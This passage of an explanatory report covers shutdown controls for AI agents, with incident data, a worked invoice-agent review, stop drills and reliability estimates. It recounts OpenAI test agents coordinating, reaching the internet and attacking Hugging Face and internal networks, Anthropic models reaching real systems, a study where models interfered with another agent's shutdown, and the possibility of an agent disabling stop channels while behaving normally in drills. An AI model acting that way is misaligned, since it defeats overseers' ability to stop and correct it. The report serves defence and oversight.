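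In the other 241 cases, an institution usually stopped the system. Companies withdrew their own products in 76, regulators intervened in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud companies in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped only 32.

The models also classified the 972 cases without a stop by whether one would have been feasible. In 340, somebody could have used an existing stop but didn't. A stop was also possible in the other 632, but the authority to order or carry it out was missing in 506 and the technical means were missing in 126. These proportions varied with the kind of harm and how autonomous the system was.

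| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technical means missing | Share missing technical means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 8% |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 | 10% |
| Harm from information | 236 | 50 | 17% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 80% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 13% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 42% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 86% |

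The last row is limited evidence that designers of agents mostly fail to build the technical means. It covers only 35 incidents, and of the 30 that lacked technical means, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents. "Technical means" is also broader than a kill switch. One of Perez's examples is a Tesla on Autopilot that had brakes but no reliable trigger for using them. It drove under a lorry in 2016 because its cameras didn't distinguish the lorry from a bright sky.

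### How far to trust the coding

Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of the retained incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some of this agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for that:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.46 for what stopped the system, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement. It was only 0.32 for feasibility. Perez points out that kappa can look low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here.

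Two models can also agree and both be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, chosen from the harder ones, and changed the coding of five. He had no measure of agreement for the split between missing authority and missing technology. That split also depends heavily on his rule that deepfakes and similar content count as missing authority, because what is mainly missing is a legal duty to remove them. A reader who thinks the main obstacle is that software can't reliably screen such content would reclassify many of the 506 cases as missing technology. The finding that most systems kept running is therefore much better supported than the explanation of why they did.

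The 80% is not the chance that a system will keep running once it starts to cause harm. The database is a list of things that went wrong. If the invoice company stopped its agents after two forged payments, it would probably tell nobody, and the incident would never reach the database. The coding rules also don't count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm is already complete. When a security robot hit a child in a shopping mall, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez counts this as no stop.

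### What developers disclose and companies report

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them, but found none for four agents that can run autonomously (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n). On some business platforms, customers can stop all their agents or withdraw the deployment, but cannot stop a single agent.

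The index relies on public documents and developers' corrections rather than tests of the agents, so an agent without a documented way to stop it may still have one. But a customer can't plan around a control that the supplier hasn't described. The documents contained little safety information in general. The index has eight fields per agent on safety and evaluation, and 135 of the 240 entries were empty.

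The survey is from Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling sensitive data and so benefits from alarming results. Its *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026) draws on answers from 459 security, compliance and technology professionals, who described their own organisations' controls in the second quarter of that year. The most quoted result is that 79% lacked a kill switch, but the report gives 70% elsewhere.

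The report's 79% figure refers to an automated mechanism for ending a misbehaving agent, while its 70% figure refers to a formal, documented ability to end one on demand. Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gap Continues Growing* (2026), a company blog post, describes the 79% as lacking a *tested* kill switch. These definitions differ because a company could have a documented procedure that nobody has automated, or an automated one that nobody has tested.

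Both percentages appear to cover all 459 respondents, but only 64% of their organisations had AI in production, and the rest may have had nothing to switch off. If every kill switch belonged to an organisation with AI in production, between 33% and 47% of those organisations had one. Even then, at least half lacked one, which is a serious gap.

The evidence that the gap is widening is weaker. Kiteworks compares the 79% with 60% in its December 2025 forecast report, *Data Security and Compliance Risk*, which used a different sample of 225 people. In that sample, 59% had human review of AI actions and 58% monitored their systems, while 40% had a kill switch, so Kiteworks concluded that companies had invested more in watching AI than in stopping it. But in the later survey, human review and monitoring were each at only about 30%. Half of the companies with human review are unlikely to have dropped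 it within months, so the two surveys probably measured different things or different kinds of company.

### Possible causes

None of these sources asked organisations why they had no kill switch. Some conditions that could explain it are well documented, while others are conjecture.

A company can't plan how to shut down AI agents it doesn't know about. In the Kiteworks survey, 56% of organisations had not included AI systems in their data inventories, and 65% had discovered employees using unapproved AI tools in the past year. The survey doesn't show that an incomplete inventory causes a missing kill switch, since a careless company might neglect both.

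**Borrowed credentials.** Suppose a clerk sets up an invoice agent with her own login. It works on the first day, and nobody has to ask the bank for a new account, but the agent has no separate identity that the company can revoke. It is unclear how often companies do this, so we can only guess how much it contributes to the problem.

**Divided ownership.** Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on HubSpot's platform as a joint product. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the business that builds the agent can't inspect the model's behaviour. Each could assume that the other has planned how to stop the agent. Responsibility can be just as unclear within a company. According to Kiteworks, 39% of organisations add AI data governance to somebody's existing job, and only 24% have a dedicated team. In the invoice company, finance owns the payment process, the engineers own the orchestrator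 and IT issues the credentials. All three can truthfully report that their part works, even though nobody is responsible for stopping the whole system.

**Trust in the model.** A team may treat an instruction in the prompt, or the provider's training, as its stop control. There is little evidence of how many teams do this, but they might because a short test can easily miss rare failures. At the failure rates Biyani and colleagues measured, between 0.8% and 3.6%, a team that tried a stop order ten times before launch would have a 69% to 92% chance of seeing no failures.

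Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms define safety mainly through compliance and data security. Of the 30 agents they studied, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, but only five had no documented compliance standard. A customer who reviews such a product will find much more about who can read its data than about how to halt it.

Dependence on an AI system explains why a company might hesitate to use a kill switch, or to interrupt the service to install one, better than it explains why the company launched without one. Stopping a system is expensive once a business relies on it. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says that workflows could be disrupted overnight if a model became unavailable. That is one vendor's opinion, but the invoice company's case supports it, because replacing the agents would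 take 60 clerks. The company becomes this dependent only after launch, when the clerks have moved to other work.

**Pressure to launch.** Kiteworks blames companies for deploying AI first and planning containment later, though its survey shows only that the controls are missing. The invoice company's figures show how a reasonable team could make this choice. If adding a kill switch delayed the launch by a week, the company would forgo the work of 60 clerks, worth £1,200 an hour at £20 each, or about £200,000 over a week of round-the-clock operation. In the earlier comparison, a gateway that checks every request reduced the loss from one fraud by about £360,000. On those figures, the delay is worthwhile only if the chance of such a fraud is above 56%.

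But if the forged invoices arrive in the evening and nobody can stop the agents until morning, ten hours of payments total £3.6 million. If a kill switch would prevent nearly all of that loss, the delay is worthwhile even if the probability of such a fraud is only about 6%. A team that considers only the smaller fraud can leave out the kill switch and believe its calculation is sound. The launch team also bears the cost of a delay at once, while the cost of a fraud may fall much later on another department.

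### Knight Capital

The best-documented failure of this kind involved an automated router, not AI. In 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital used the router to send customers' orders to exchanges. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against the company by the US markets regulator, the SEC, a technician installing new software missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still held a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 and that could no longer detect when it had filled an order.

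On the morning of 1 August, the server began processing 212 customer orders and kept trading after it had filled them. In about 45 minutes, the router sent millions of orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. This left Knight with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, on which it eventually lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails about an error caused by the faulty installation, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but they couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from because the account held trades from several sources. A company whose agents share a login would have the same difficulty.

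Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and no automatic check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. It had set a $2 million limit for the account, but exceeding it didn't block further orders. The main monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits. Without guidance on when to disconnect the router, the technology team tried to repair it while it was still trading. The team removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then developed the same fault.

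If Knight's positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second, so an automatic block at that limit would have prevented almost all of the loss. Even a manual disconnection after five minutes would have avoided about $400 million, assuming the loss also grew steadily. Knight would still have had to sell whatever it had already bought.

Preventing the error would have cost even less. The SEC concluded that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the event. But that check would have caught only this mistake, while a limit on total positions would also have contained faults that nobody had anticipated.

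Of the possible causes, the best supported is that organisations' reviews examine other things. Knight's first review under a new market rule mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Neither that review nor the later ones considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

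Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, so ignorance of the technology is not a good explanation. There is less evidence about whether launch pressure contributed. The new software was for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August, less than a month after the SEC approved it, but the SEC doesn't attribute the mistake to haste. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first enforcement action under the market rule, according to the SEC (2013).

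### The Hugging Face incident

Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and were supposed to work separately. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research that Perez cites.

According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected and stopped the activity on its servers before OpenAI made contact. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

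OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of the timeline. A security alert prompted OpenAI to investigate on 19 July and begin stopping the tests. The next day, nine days after the agents gained control of Hugging Face servers, its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's defences had protected its own systems, but the agents were running on OpenAI's computers, and between 13 and 19 July they had turned to OpenAI's internal networks.

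OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and saw agents reaching the internet when they should have had no access. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident, repaired the affected service and allowed testing to resume. The leaders of that response did not know about the agents' message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

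A planned stop would therefore have helped. OpenAI could already halt its tests, but it had no rule for halting them at the first sign of trouble. If any unauthorised internet connection had automatically halted the test until somebody explained the connection, the agents would have stopped about six weeks before the attack. A rule against restarting before staff had found the cause might have kept the tests from resuming in July. The stop would also have had to cover all 1,200 agents, since halting one would have achieved little. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that testing agents one at a time can miss what they do together.

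Of the suggested causes, divided ownership best fits the timeline, because the people who saw the warning signs did not decide whether testing continued. OpenAI's response also suggests a trade-off between control and speed. After the incident, it said it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity", but this doesn't show that it had previously left the controls out to move faster.

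Preventing the attack mattered at least as much as being able to stop it. OpenAI had left its usual deployment safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the safeguards it uses in production would have recognised the activity as unsafe. A test without those safeguards needs stronger isolation and closer monitoring to replace them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company regards the incident as much as a failure of alignment (the models didn't behave as their developers intended) as of security. Better training might have prevented the attack, but OpenAI could not have relied on training to stop the models.

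The account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI's request and examined only the period from 7 to 13 July, so their investigation can't independently confirm who knew what in May. But OpenAI had little to gain by inventing a warning it failed to act on, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that there were several warning signs.

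### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure in July 2026 and expanded its account in September. A configuration mistake had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet, and a few of its models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot.

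A kill switch that depended on a person would probably have done little here. The testers expected the models to attack simulated targets, so an attack on a real one might not have looked unusual. An automatic stop on any outside connection could have worked, provided it didn't depend on the same faulty configuration.

Prevention was the better option. Before starting a test, an engineer can try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and cancel the test if the attempt succeeds. The instructions to the models could not replace this check, because telling a model that it is in a simulation doesn't disconnect it from the internet. The instructions may even have removed a reason for the models to hold back, though that is conjecture.

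The TechRadar article argues that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented Anthropic's incidents or the activity of OpenAI's agents. This is a good argument against relying on a government order or a switch that turns off everything. But the remedy it recommends is also a kill switch, since it is a prepared way to revoke one agent's access without disturbing anything else.

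## How an architecture review locates and tests the shutdown controls

An architecture review is a structured examination of a system's design before launch, with power to delay the launch. It will find more if it starts from everything the system could do to the outside world, and looks for something that could stop each effect, than if it starts from the existing controls. Knight Capital's reviews started from the existing controls. Starting from the possible effects would have shown that the firm had no procedure for halting its router.

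Finance, the engineers and IT each run part of the invoice system, so all three have to join the review. The person who leads it shouldn't be responsible for meeting the launch date.

### The procedure

1. List every agent and every credential. Include the sub-agents that the orchestrator can start and any ordinary program that acts on what an agent writes.
2. Trace each path from the model's output to an outside effect, such as a payment, an email or a changed record.
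3. Mark the control points on each path.
4. Look for paths with no control point, and for control points that depend on the same server, login or administrator.
5. For each path, write down who may order a stop, the trigger, the time limit, the safe state, and a fallback in case the stop fails.
6. Test the stop on every path.
7. Record what nobody can stop and how much harm it could do.
8. Approve the launch, restrict it or refuse it.

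Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, tells companies to catalogue API keys, the accounts that programs use, the tokens that pass authority from one program to another, and the chains of trust between services. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, suggests a quick check of such a catalogue by picking a program's account at random and timing how long it takes to find out what the account can reach and what it has done in the last 90 days.

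Reviewers should also trace paths backwards from their effects. For example, the bank can list every login that may send payments from the company's account. If any of those logins is missing from the company's own list, the reviewers have found a path that nobody traced.

The time limit in step 5 depends on how much the company can afford to lose. If that amount is £60,000, the agents can run for ten minutes after the first forged payment. If detecting the fraud and deciding what to do take eight of those minutes, the stop has two minutes to take effect.

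The finished map also helps a company avoid shutting down more than it needs to. Saul recommends using such preparation to build a decision tree that covers what the company can isolate without breaking production and what doing nothing would cost. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations that don't understand the scope of an AI incident may suspend systems more than necessary.

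### Finding stops that are missing, late or out of order

A path can have a control point and still lack a stop that works in practice. Reviewers can look for such cases with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson and widely used in aviation and other hazardous industries. Many older methods look for parts that might break, while STPA treats an accident as a failure of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a system can suffer a loss even when every component operates properly.

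The analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then diagram the control structure, showing which people and programs send commands to which others and what information comes back. Next, they work out how each command could be unsafe. Finally, they look for what could cause each unsafe command or prevent a correct one from taking effect.

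Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a research agent that might steal an AI company's code. One of the orders in the analysis was a team's order to shut down the deployment. The team might fail to give it while code was leaking, give it when nothing was leaking, give it too late, or keep the system down too long after resolving the problem.

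For the order to stop the invoice agents, the same exercise produces the following results.

| How the order goes wrong | Example | Possible cause | Change to the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Nobody stops the agents while they pay forged invoices | The clerk who takes the supplier's call has no access to a stop control | A button on the clerk's screen that holds payments to new accounts |
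| Unnecessary | The system halts all payments at the end of a normal quarter | The trigger treats a rise in new suppliers as fraud | A hold on new accounts before a full stop |
| Late | The order reaches the gateway after the bank has released the payments | The operator waits for a manager to agree | Authority for the operator to act alone |
| Out of order | An engineer disconnects the orchestrator's machine before the stop order reaches it, and the agents resume when someone reconnects it | The written procedure doesn't give an order for the steps | An orchestrator that checks the stop setting before it resumes any work |
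| Ends too soon | The agents restart with forged invoices still in the inbox | One person can clear the stop | Two approvals and a check of the inbox |

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used STPA to analyse a generic AI company whose staff work with a coding agent. One unsafe order they found was a kill command issued after the agent had already produced harmful output. They describe two possible causes. The safety team might recognise the need to stop the agent but have to follow a slow decision procedure, or a warning might sit in a queue before it reaches them. A test of the kill command alone would find neither problem.

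They also count any dependency that prevents a safe shutdown as a hazard. Suppose the invoice company's warehouse software accepts a delivery only after an agent has approved the supplier's invoice. Stopping the agents would also close the warehouse, so staff would hesitate to stop them. Carlucci and colleagues would require the company to restore its ability to shut the agents down before letting the agents continue any safety-relevant work.

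In a related analysis of AI developers' published safety frameworks, the same researchers found a named team that could temporarily widen a model's internal deployment, but no named person or team that could narrow it. The developers may have assigned that job without publishing it. Reviewers can check for the same gap by asking who can reduce an agent's permissions as well as who can extend them.

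The evidence that STPA prevents incidents is encouraging but thin. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Google judged in hindsight that doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, but this concerned reliability, not AI. The results also depend on the analysts, who can draw different control structures and find different hazards. STPA doesn't estimate how likely a hazard is. A small company could begin by analysing only the stop order, a much smaller job than Google's.

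### The invoice agent's review

Suppose the reviewers trace six paths in the invoice system. An arrow in the table means that one part passes something to the next.

| Path | Control points | Who stops it, when and how fast | Safe state and fallback | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent → gateway → bank | Orchestrator, gateway, tokens stored in the gateway | The duty operator, or automatically above £30,000 an hour to new accounts; 6 seconds | No new payments, and clerks pay urgent bills. Fallback: the bank blocks the gateway's login | Two controls share a message server |
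| Payments already in the bank's queue | The bank | The duty operator telephones after any full stop; 5 minutes | The bank holds the whole batch. Fallback: recall requests | Nobody answers the bank's line between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m. |
| Script written by an agent → network | Sandbox, network | The duty operator, if an unknown program appears; 1 minute | Sandbox frozen, copied and then destroyed. Fallback: disconnect the machine | Passes |
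| Agent → gateway → email to suppliers | Gateway | The duty operator, with any full stop; 6 seconds | No further emails. Fallback: disable the agents' mailbox | Passes, but nobody can recall an email |
| Model → web search on the provider's servers | Inference service | The duty operator, if invoice data appears in a search; 1 minute | The company cancels its model key. Fallback: the provider suspends the account | The agents don't need web search, so the company turns it off |
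| Agent → shared folder → accounting program → bank | None | Nobody | None | Fails |

The path that fails carries foreign payments. The gateway can't handle these, so the agents write them to a file in a shared folder. At 6 p.m. each day, a ten-year-old accounting program uploads the file to the bank using its own login. The engineers left the program off their list because it contains no AI. The reviewers find it only when they compare the engineers' list with the bank's.

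If the operator stops all three agents at 5 p.m., the accounting program still sends the file an hour later. A typical file has 40 payments worth £20,000 in total, but a forger who knew about this route could add many more. The gateway can't block the payments because it handles only a request to save a file, which its rules allow.

To fix this, the engineers extend the gateway to handle foreign payments and make the accounting program send its file through it. They also label each payment with the agent or clerk who entered it, so that a stop can hold the agents' payments without blocking the clerks'. Finally, they ask the bank to cancel the program's old login, because otherwise the old route would stay open even if the new one passed its tests.

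| Path after the redesign | Control points | Who stops it, when and how fast | Safe state and fallback | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent → shared folder → accounting program → gateway → bank | Gateway | The duty operator, with any full stop; 6 seconds | The agents' payments stay in the file, marked as held. Fallback: the bank blocks the gateway's login | Passes after a drill that runs past 6 p.m. |

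The shared message server is less obvious because the diagram shows two separate controls. The orchestrator and the gateway both receive stop orders through that server, so one outage would leave both running. The engineers give the gateway its own connection to the stop service, on a different network.

### What the joint guidance asks for

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, published on 1 May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies, recommends for the design stage that workflows include points where people can monitor and interrupt a running task, approve decisions and reverse actions afterwards. It also advises several overlapping layers of security so that no single failure exposes the system.

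For development, the agencies advise engineers to build in fail-safe defaults, a way to return to an earlier version, and rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges. For deployment, the agencies recommend starting with limited access and autonomy and increasing both in stages. Operators should test their procedures for containing a compromised agent and run agents where they can't write to the logs. Once the system is running, monitoring should be able to trigger an alert or a pause, and rate limits should interrupt long-running tasks.

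This is good advice, but it doesn't specify which component has to enforce an interruption, how quickly, or whether a stop must reach sub-agents and queued work. A company could claim to offer "interruption during task execution" with a button that only sends the model a message. The agencies recommend checking every request at a central point, which in the invoice system would be the gateway, but they don't connect that check to the ability to stop. They wrote for many kinds of system and probably couldn't name one component that would suit them all, so each company's review has to settle the question.

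The agencies recommend that agents stop and consult a person when a situation is uncertain. This depends on the agent noticing the uncertainty, so it helps with an unreadable invoice but not with a convincing forgery.

The agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that pays out £360,000 an hour is hard to describe as low-risk, so a reviewer who followed the guidance strictly might reject the design before examining its shutdown controls. The company could have the agents check invoices and clerks release the payments, but it would need enough clerks to keep up.

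Three US agencies published more specific practices in October 2026, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they include checking that shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent after an incident. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the monitoring layers named in the practices leave out identities and access tokens. The author has a commercial interest in the subject, but the omission would matter to the invoice company, whose agents need a token for every payment.

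### Stop drills

A stop drill is a rehearsed stop that checks whether all activity and access end. The Homeland Security News Wire article mentioned earlier calls it a stand-down drill and argues that an organisation should not give agents access to its systems until they have passed one as a team.

The article describes this drill as making sure that agents will obey an order to stop, but a better drill would test whether the controls work even if they disobey. Engineers can replace the model with a simple program that ignores every stop message and keeps requesting payments as fast as it can. If the gateway refuses every request, the company has tested its enforcement without relying on the model to obey. Running the drill with the real model is also worthwhile, because the model may try routes that the engineers didn't think of.

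Some misbehaviour appears only when several agents run together. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* reports a study by Knecht, Schaller and colleagues that tested whether 17 models would interfere with another agent's shutdown. The models interfered in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. These were controlled experiments, so they don't show how often models would interfere in an ordinary business.

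Load matters because a stop order can get stuck behind thousands of payment requests if both travel through the same message server. A gateway that closes in 6 seconds when traffic is light might then take several minutes during a surge.

Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* suggests a drill for companies that run broadband networks. An employee gives an agent several harmless changes to make, then withdraws permission halfway through, while a notification and an account update are still waiting to go out. Someone then checks independently that the waiting actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the child tasks ended and the logs recorded what happened.

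The invoice company could adapt this by having its agents pay test invoices into accounts it owns. Both sub-agents run at ten times their normal rate, together requesting 120 payments a minute. Some payments are waiting in the bank's queue, the shared folder contains a file of foreign payments, and a script written by an agent is running in the sandbox. Before the stop, the testers confirm that payments are arriving in the test accounts, because a broken test system would otherwise look like a successful stop.

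After the operator orders the stop, the testers try each agent credential from another machine and look for programs still running. They restart the orchestrator to check that it doesn't start the agents again. They need to keep watching for longer than the longest delay in the system. The accounting program runs only at 6 p.m., so a drill from noon to 2 p.m. would miss the path that failed the review.

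The company shouldn't accept an agent's report that it has stopped. TechRadar's article recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and relying on logs kept by the systems that receive its requests. For the invoice agents, those logs are the bank's records. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes a similar standard for military systems. Operators would have to show that they can revoke authority across all delegated processes and that independent records confirm the result.

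Some drills should include a fault. The testers might block the gateway's connection to the stop service and check that the operator's screen shows the stop as unconfirmed. They might also make the duty operator unavailable and time the deputy's response. After a real incident, the company can replay the forged invoices that caused it. The US agencies recommend such replays to check that strengthened controls would have caught the original incident, according to National Law Review.

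An older version of CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs)* recommends that outside experts regularly test an organisation's defences, sometimes without warning. An announced drill is enough to test the equipment, but an unannounced one also shows whether anyone notices the alarm and knows what to do. A few people still have to know about an unannounced drill so they can end it safely.

### Estimating how reliable a stop is

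A kill switch is rarely used, so it can break without anyone noticing until they test it or need it. For example, a certificate might expire, or an engineer might change a network rule and cut the gateway off from the stop service.

Suppose these hidden failures occur at a constant average rate *λ*, and the company tests the stop at intervals of *T*, repairing any fault that it finds. At time *t* after a test, the chance that the stop has failed is about *λt*, provided that this is small. The chance rises from zero just after one test to *λT* just before the next, so on average

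chance of failure on demand ≈ *λT*/2.

If a shutdown control has a hidden failure once every five years on average, or 0.2 times a year, it will be broken without anyone noticing about 10% of the time with yearly tests (0.2 × 1/2) and about 0.8% of the time with monthly tests (0.2 × (1/12)/2).

This assumes that each test can find every fault. Suppose the monthly test finds only 80% of them, because it never checks the bank or the accounting program, and a full drill once a year finds the rest. The average chance of failure is then

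0.16 × (1/12)/2 + 0.04 × 1/2 ≈ 2.7%,

which is more than three times as high. Three-quarters of it comes from the faults that the monthly test misses.

A second stop channel helps if it doesn't fail together with the first. Suppose each channel has 0.2 hidden failures a year, 10% of those failures disable both channels at once, and the company tests both every month. The channels then have 0.02 shared failures a year, and each has 0.18 separate failures.

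| How both channels come to be down | Calculation | Average chance |
|---|---|---|
| One shared failure | 0.02 × (1/12)/2 | 0.083% |
| Two separate failures | (0.18/12)²/3 | 0.0075% |
| Either | | about 0.09% |

The second calculation divides by 3 because the chance that both channels have failed separately grows with the square of *t*, the time since the last test, and the average of *t*² over a test interval of length *T* is *T*²/3.

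More than nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from failures that affect both channels, so the reviewers were right to worry about the shared message server. A third channel with the same weakness would barely reduce the risk, while cutting the share of failures that affect both channels from 10% to 5% would reduce the total to about 0.05%. Staggering the two channels' tests by two weeks also helps, because a test of either one can reveal a shared fault two weeks sooner.

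These results are only as good as the assumed failure rate, which a new system has no history to support. Drills provide some evidence. If a stop fails with probability *p* and the drills are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still give at least a 5% chance of this result is the 95% upper bound, and it is approximately

3/*n*.

After 12 successful monthly drills, the company can therefore rule out only failure probabilities above about 25% (22% by exact calculation). Lowering that bound to 1% would take 300 successful drills, and supporting the table's 0.09% would take more than 3,300, or about 280 years of monthly drills.

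Running 300 drills in one afternoon wouldn't solve this. If the network rule is correct at noon, it will probably still be correct at three, so the later drills add little. They also provide almost no evidence about whether someone will break the rule months later. A company would need about 15 years of operation without a hidden failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 0.2 a year. Ten identical gateways could accumulate those 15 years in 18 months if their failures were independent.

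None of these figures applies to an adversary, because they assume that faults occur at random, independently of when the company needs the stop. An attacker could disable both channels the day after a drill, just before submitting the forged invoices. The chance of failure would then be close to 100%, whatever the average. A capable agent working against its operators could do the same if it had access to the channels, and it could behave normally during drills.

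To learn about this risk, the company needs people to try to defeat the stop. According to The Vanguard USA, the US practices recommend that operators use both people and AI systems to test and attack their own controls before deploying them. AI systems should do this only where actions outside the test's limits couldn't harm critical systems. If the attackers fail, the company learns only that they couldn't defeat the stop with the time and access they had, which it can't convert into a percentage risk.

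### Approving, restricting or refusing the launch

Greenberg, in *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*, quotes the UK's cyber security centre as saying that an agent "is not ready for deployment" if an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. To apply this to a particular system, reviewers need more precise conditions. For the invoice agents, they could require that:

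- every path to an outside effect has a control point that the agents can't alter, and any path that could cause irreversible harm has two that don't share a dependency;
- each stop took effect within its time limit during a drill at full load;
- someone with the authority to order each stop is available whenever the agents are running;
- a senior manager has accepted in writing the harm that no stop can prevent.

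If the system meets all four, the reviewers approve it. If it fails on a path that the company can close or limit, they approve a restricted launch. Since nobody answers the bank's line at night, the agents may make payments only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. until the bank agrees to an emergency contact. If the engineers haven't finished rerouting the accounting program, clerks handle the foreign payments. The agents could also start at one payment a minute, as they would after an incident.

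The reviewers should refuse the launch if the system can't do its job without the dangerous path. For example, they should refuse an agent that controls the pressure in a chemical reactor where no independent controller can take over. Limiting the agent's hours wouldn't make it safer.

The written acceptance should give a figure, such as the £90,600 that the invoice agents could pay out before the gateway closes, less whatever the bank can still hold. The finance director should sign for that amount, because a manager is more likely to question £90,600 than "residual risk". The record should also list harm that can't be measured in money, such as emails that suppliers have already acted on.

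### Paperwork and the risks of live drills

Reviews can easily become a formality. A team under pressure to launch can list shutdown controls on a form when nobody has tested them, and a reviewer with many other forms to read may accept it.

One defence is to ask for evidence that is hard to make up at a desk. The SANS Institute suggests asking how long it would take to replace every credential, and when the organisation last did so "for real rather than on paper". The review form could require the measured time of each stop, the date of the drill and the bank's record of the last payment. The company should also count how many reviews have changed a design or delayed a launch. If fifty reviews in a row have changed nothing, it is more likely that the reviewers have stopped looking for problems than that the teams are very good.

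Shorter reviews of low-risk agents also leave more time for the agents that can move money. An agent that summarises public web pages and can't send anything outside the company might need only a page of notes.

The objection to live drills is more serious, because stopping a working system can do damage. Moving from yearly to monthly drills would cut the chance that the stop fails from 10% to 0.8%. If a working stop saves £360,000 in a fraud, that improvement is worth about £33,000 per fraud. If each drill cost £9,000, as much as a wrongful stop, the 11 extra drills would cost £99,000 a year and would be worthwhile only if the company expected at least three frauds a year. But if a ten-minute drill during a quiet hour costs £500, the extra drills would cost £5,500 a year and would be worthwhile even at one fraud every six years.

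Smaller drills can miss faults, though. Matthew Rogers, an industrial control specialist at CISA, warns that short, isolated tests can give a false impression until an organisation tests its whole system, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*. He also says organisations can start small. The invoice company could begin by testing on a copy of the system, then stop one live sub-agent, and finally stop everything with clerks ready to make urgent payments. After that, it might run the small drill every month and the full one twice a year.

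A drill can also leave the stop broken. An engineer might put the gateway into a test mode so that the drill doesn't affect real suppliers, then forget to switch it back. If this happened after one drill in 200 and nobody noticed until the next, it would add 0.5 percentage points to the chance of failure, however often the company ran drills. Every drill should therefore end with a second person confirming that the live stop works again.

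Where a full stop could injure someone, the company shouldn't run one just to test it. Chemical plants often test an emergency valve by moving it part of the way, which shows that the valve isn't stuck and doesn't interrupt the process. They test the full movement during planned maintenance. Operators of an AI system that controls equipment could do the same. Partial tests would give them less evidence that the whole stop works than a full test would, and they should take that into account when deciding how much to let the system control.

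### Changes that require a new review

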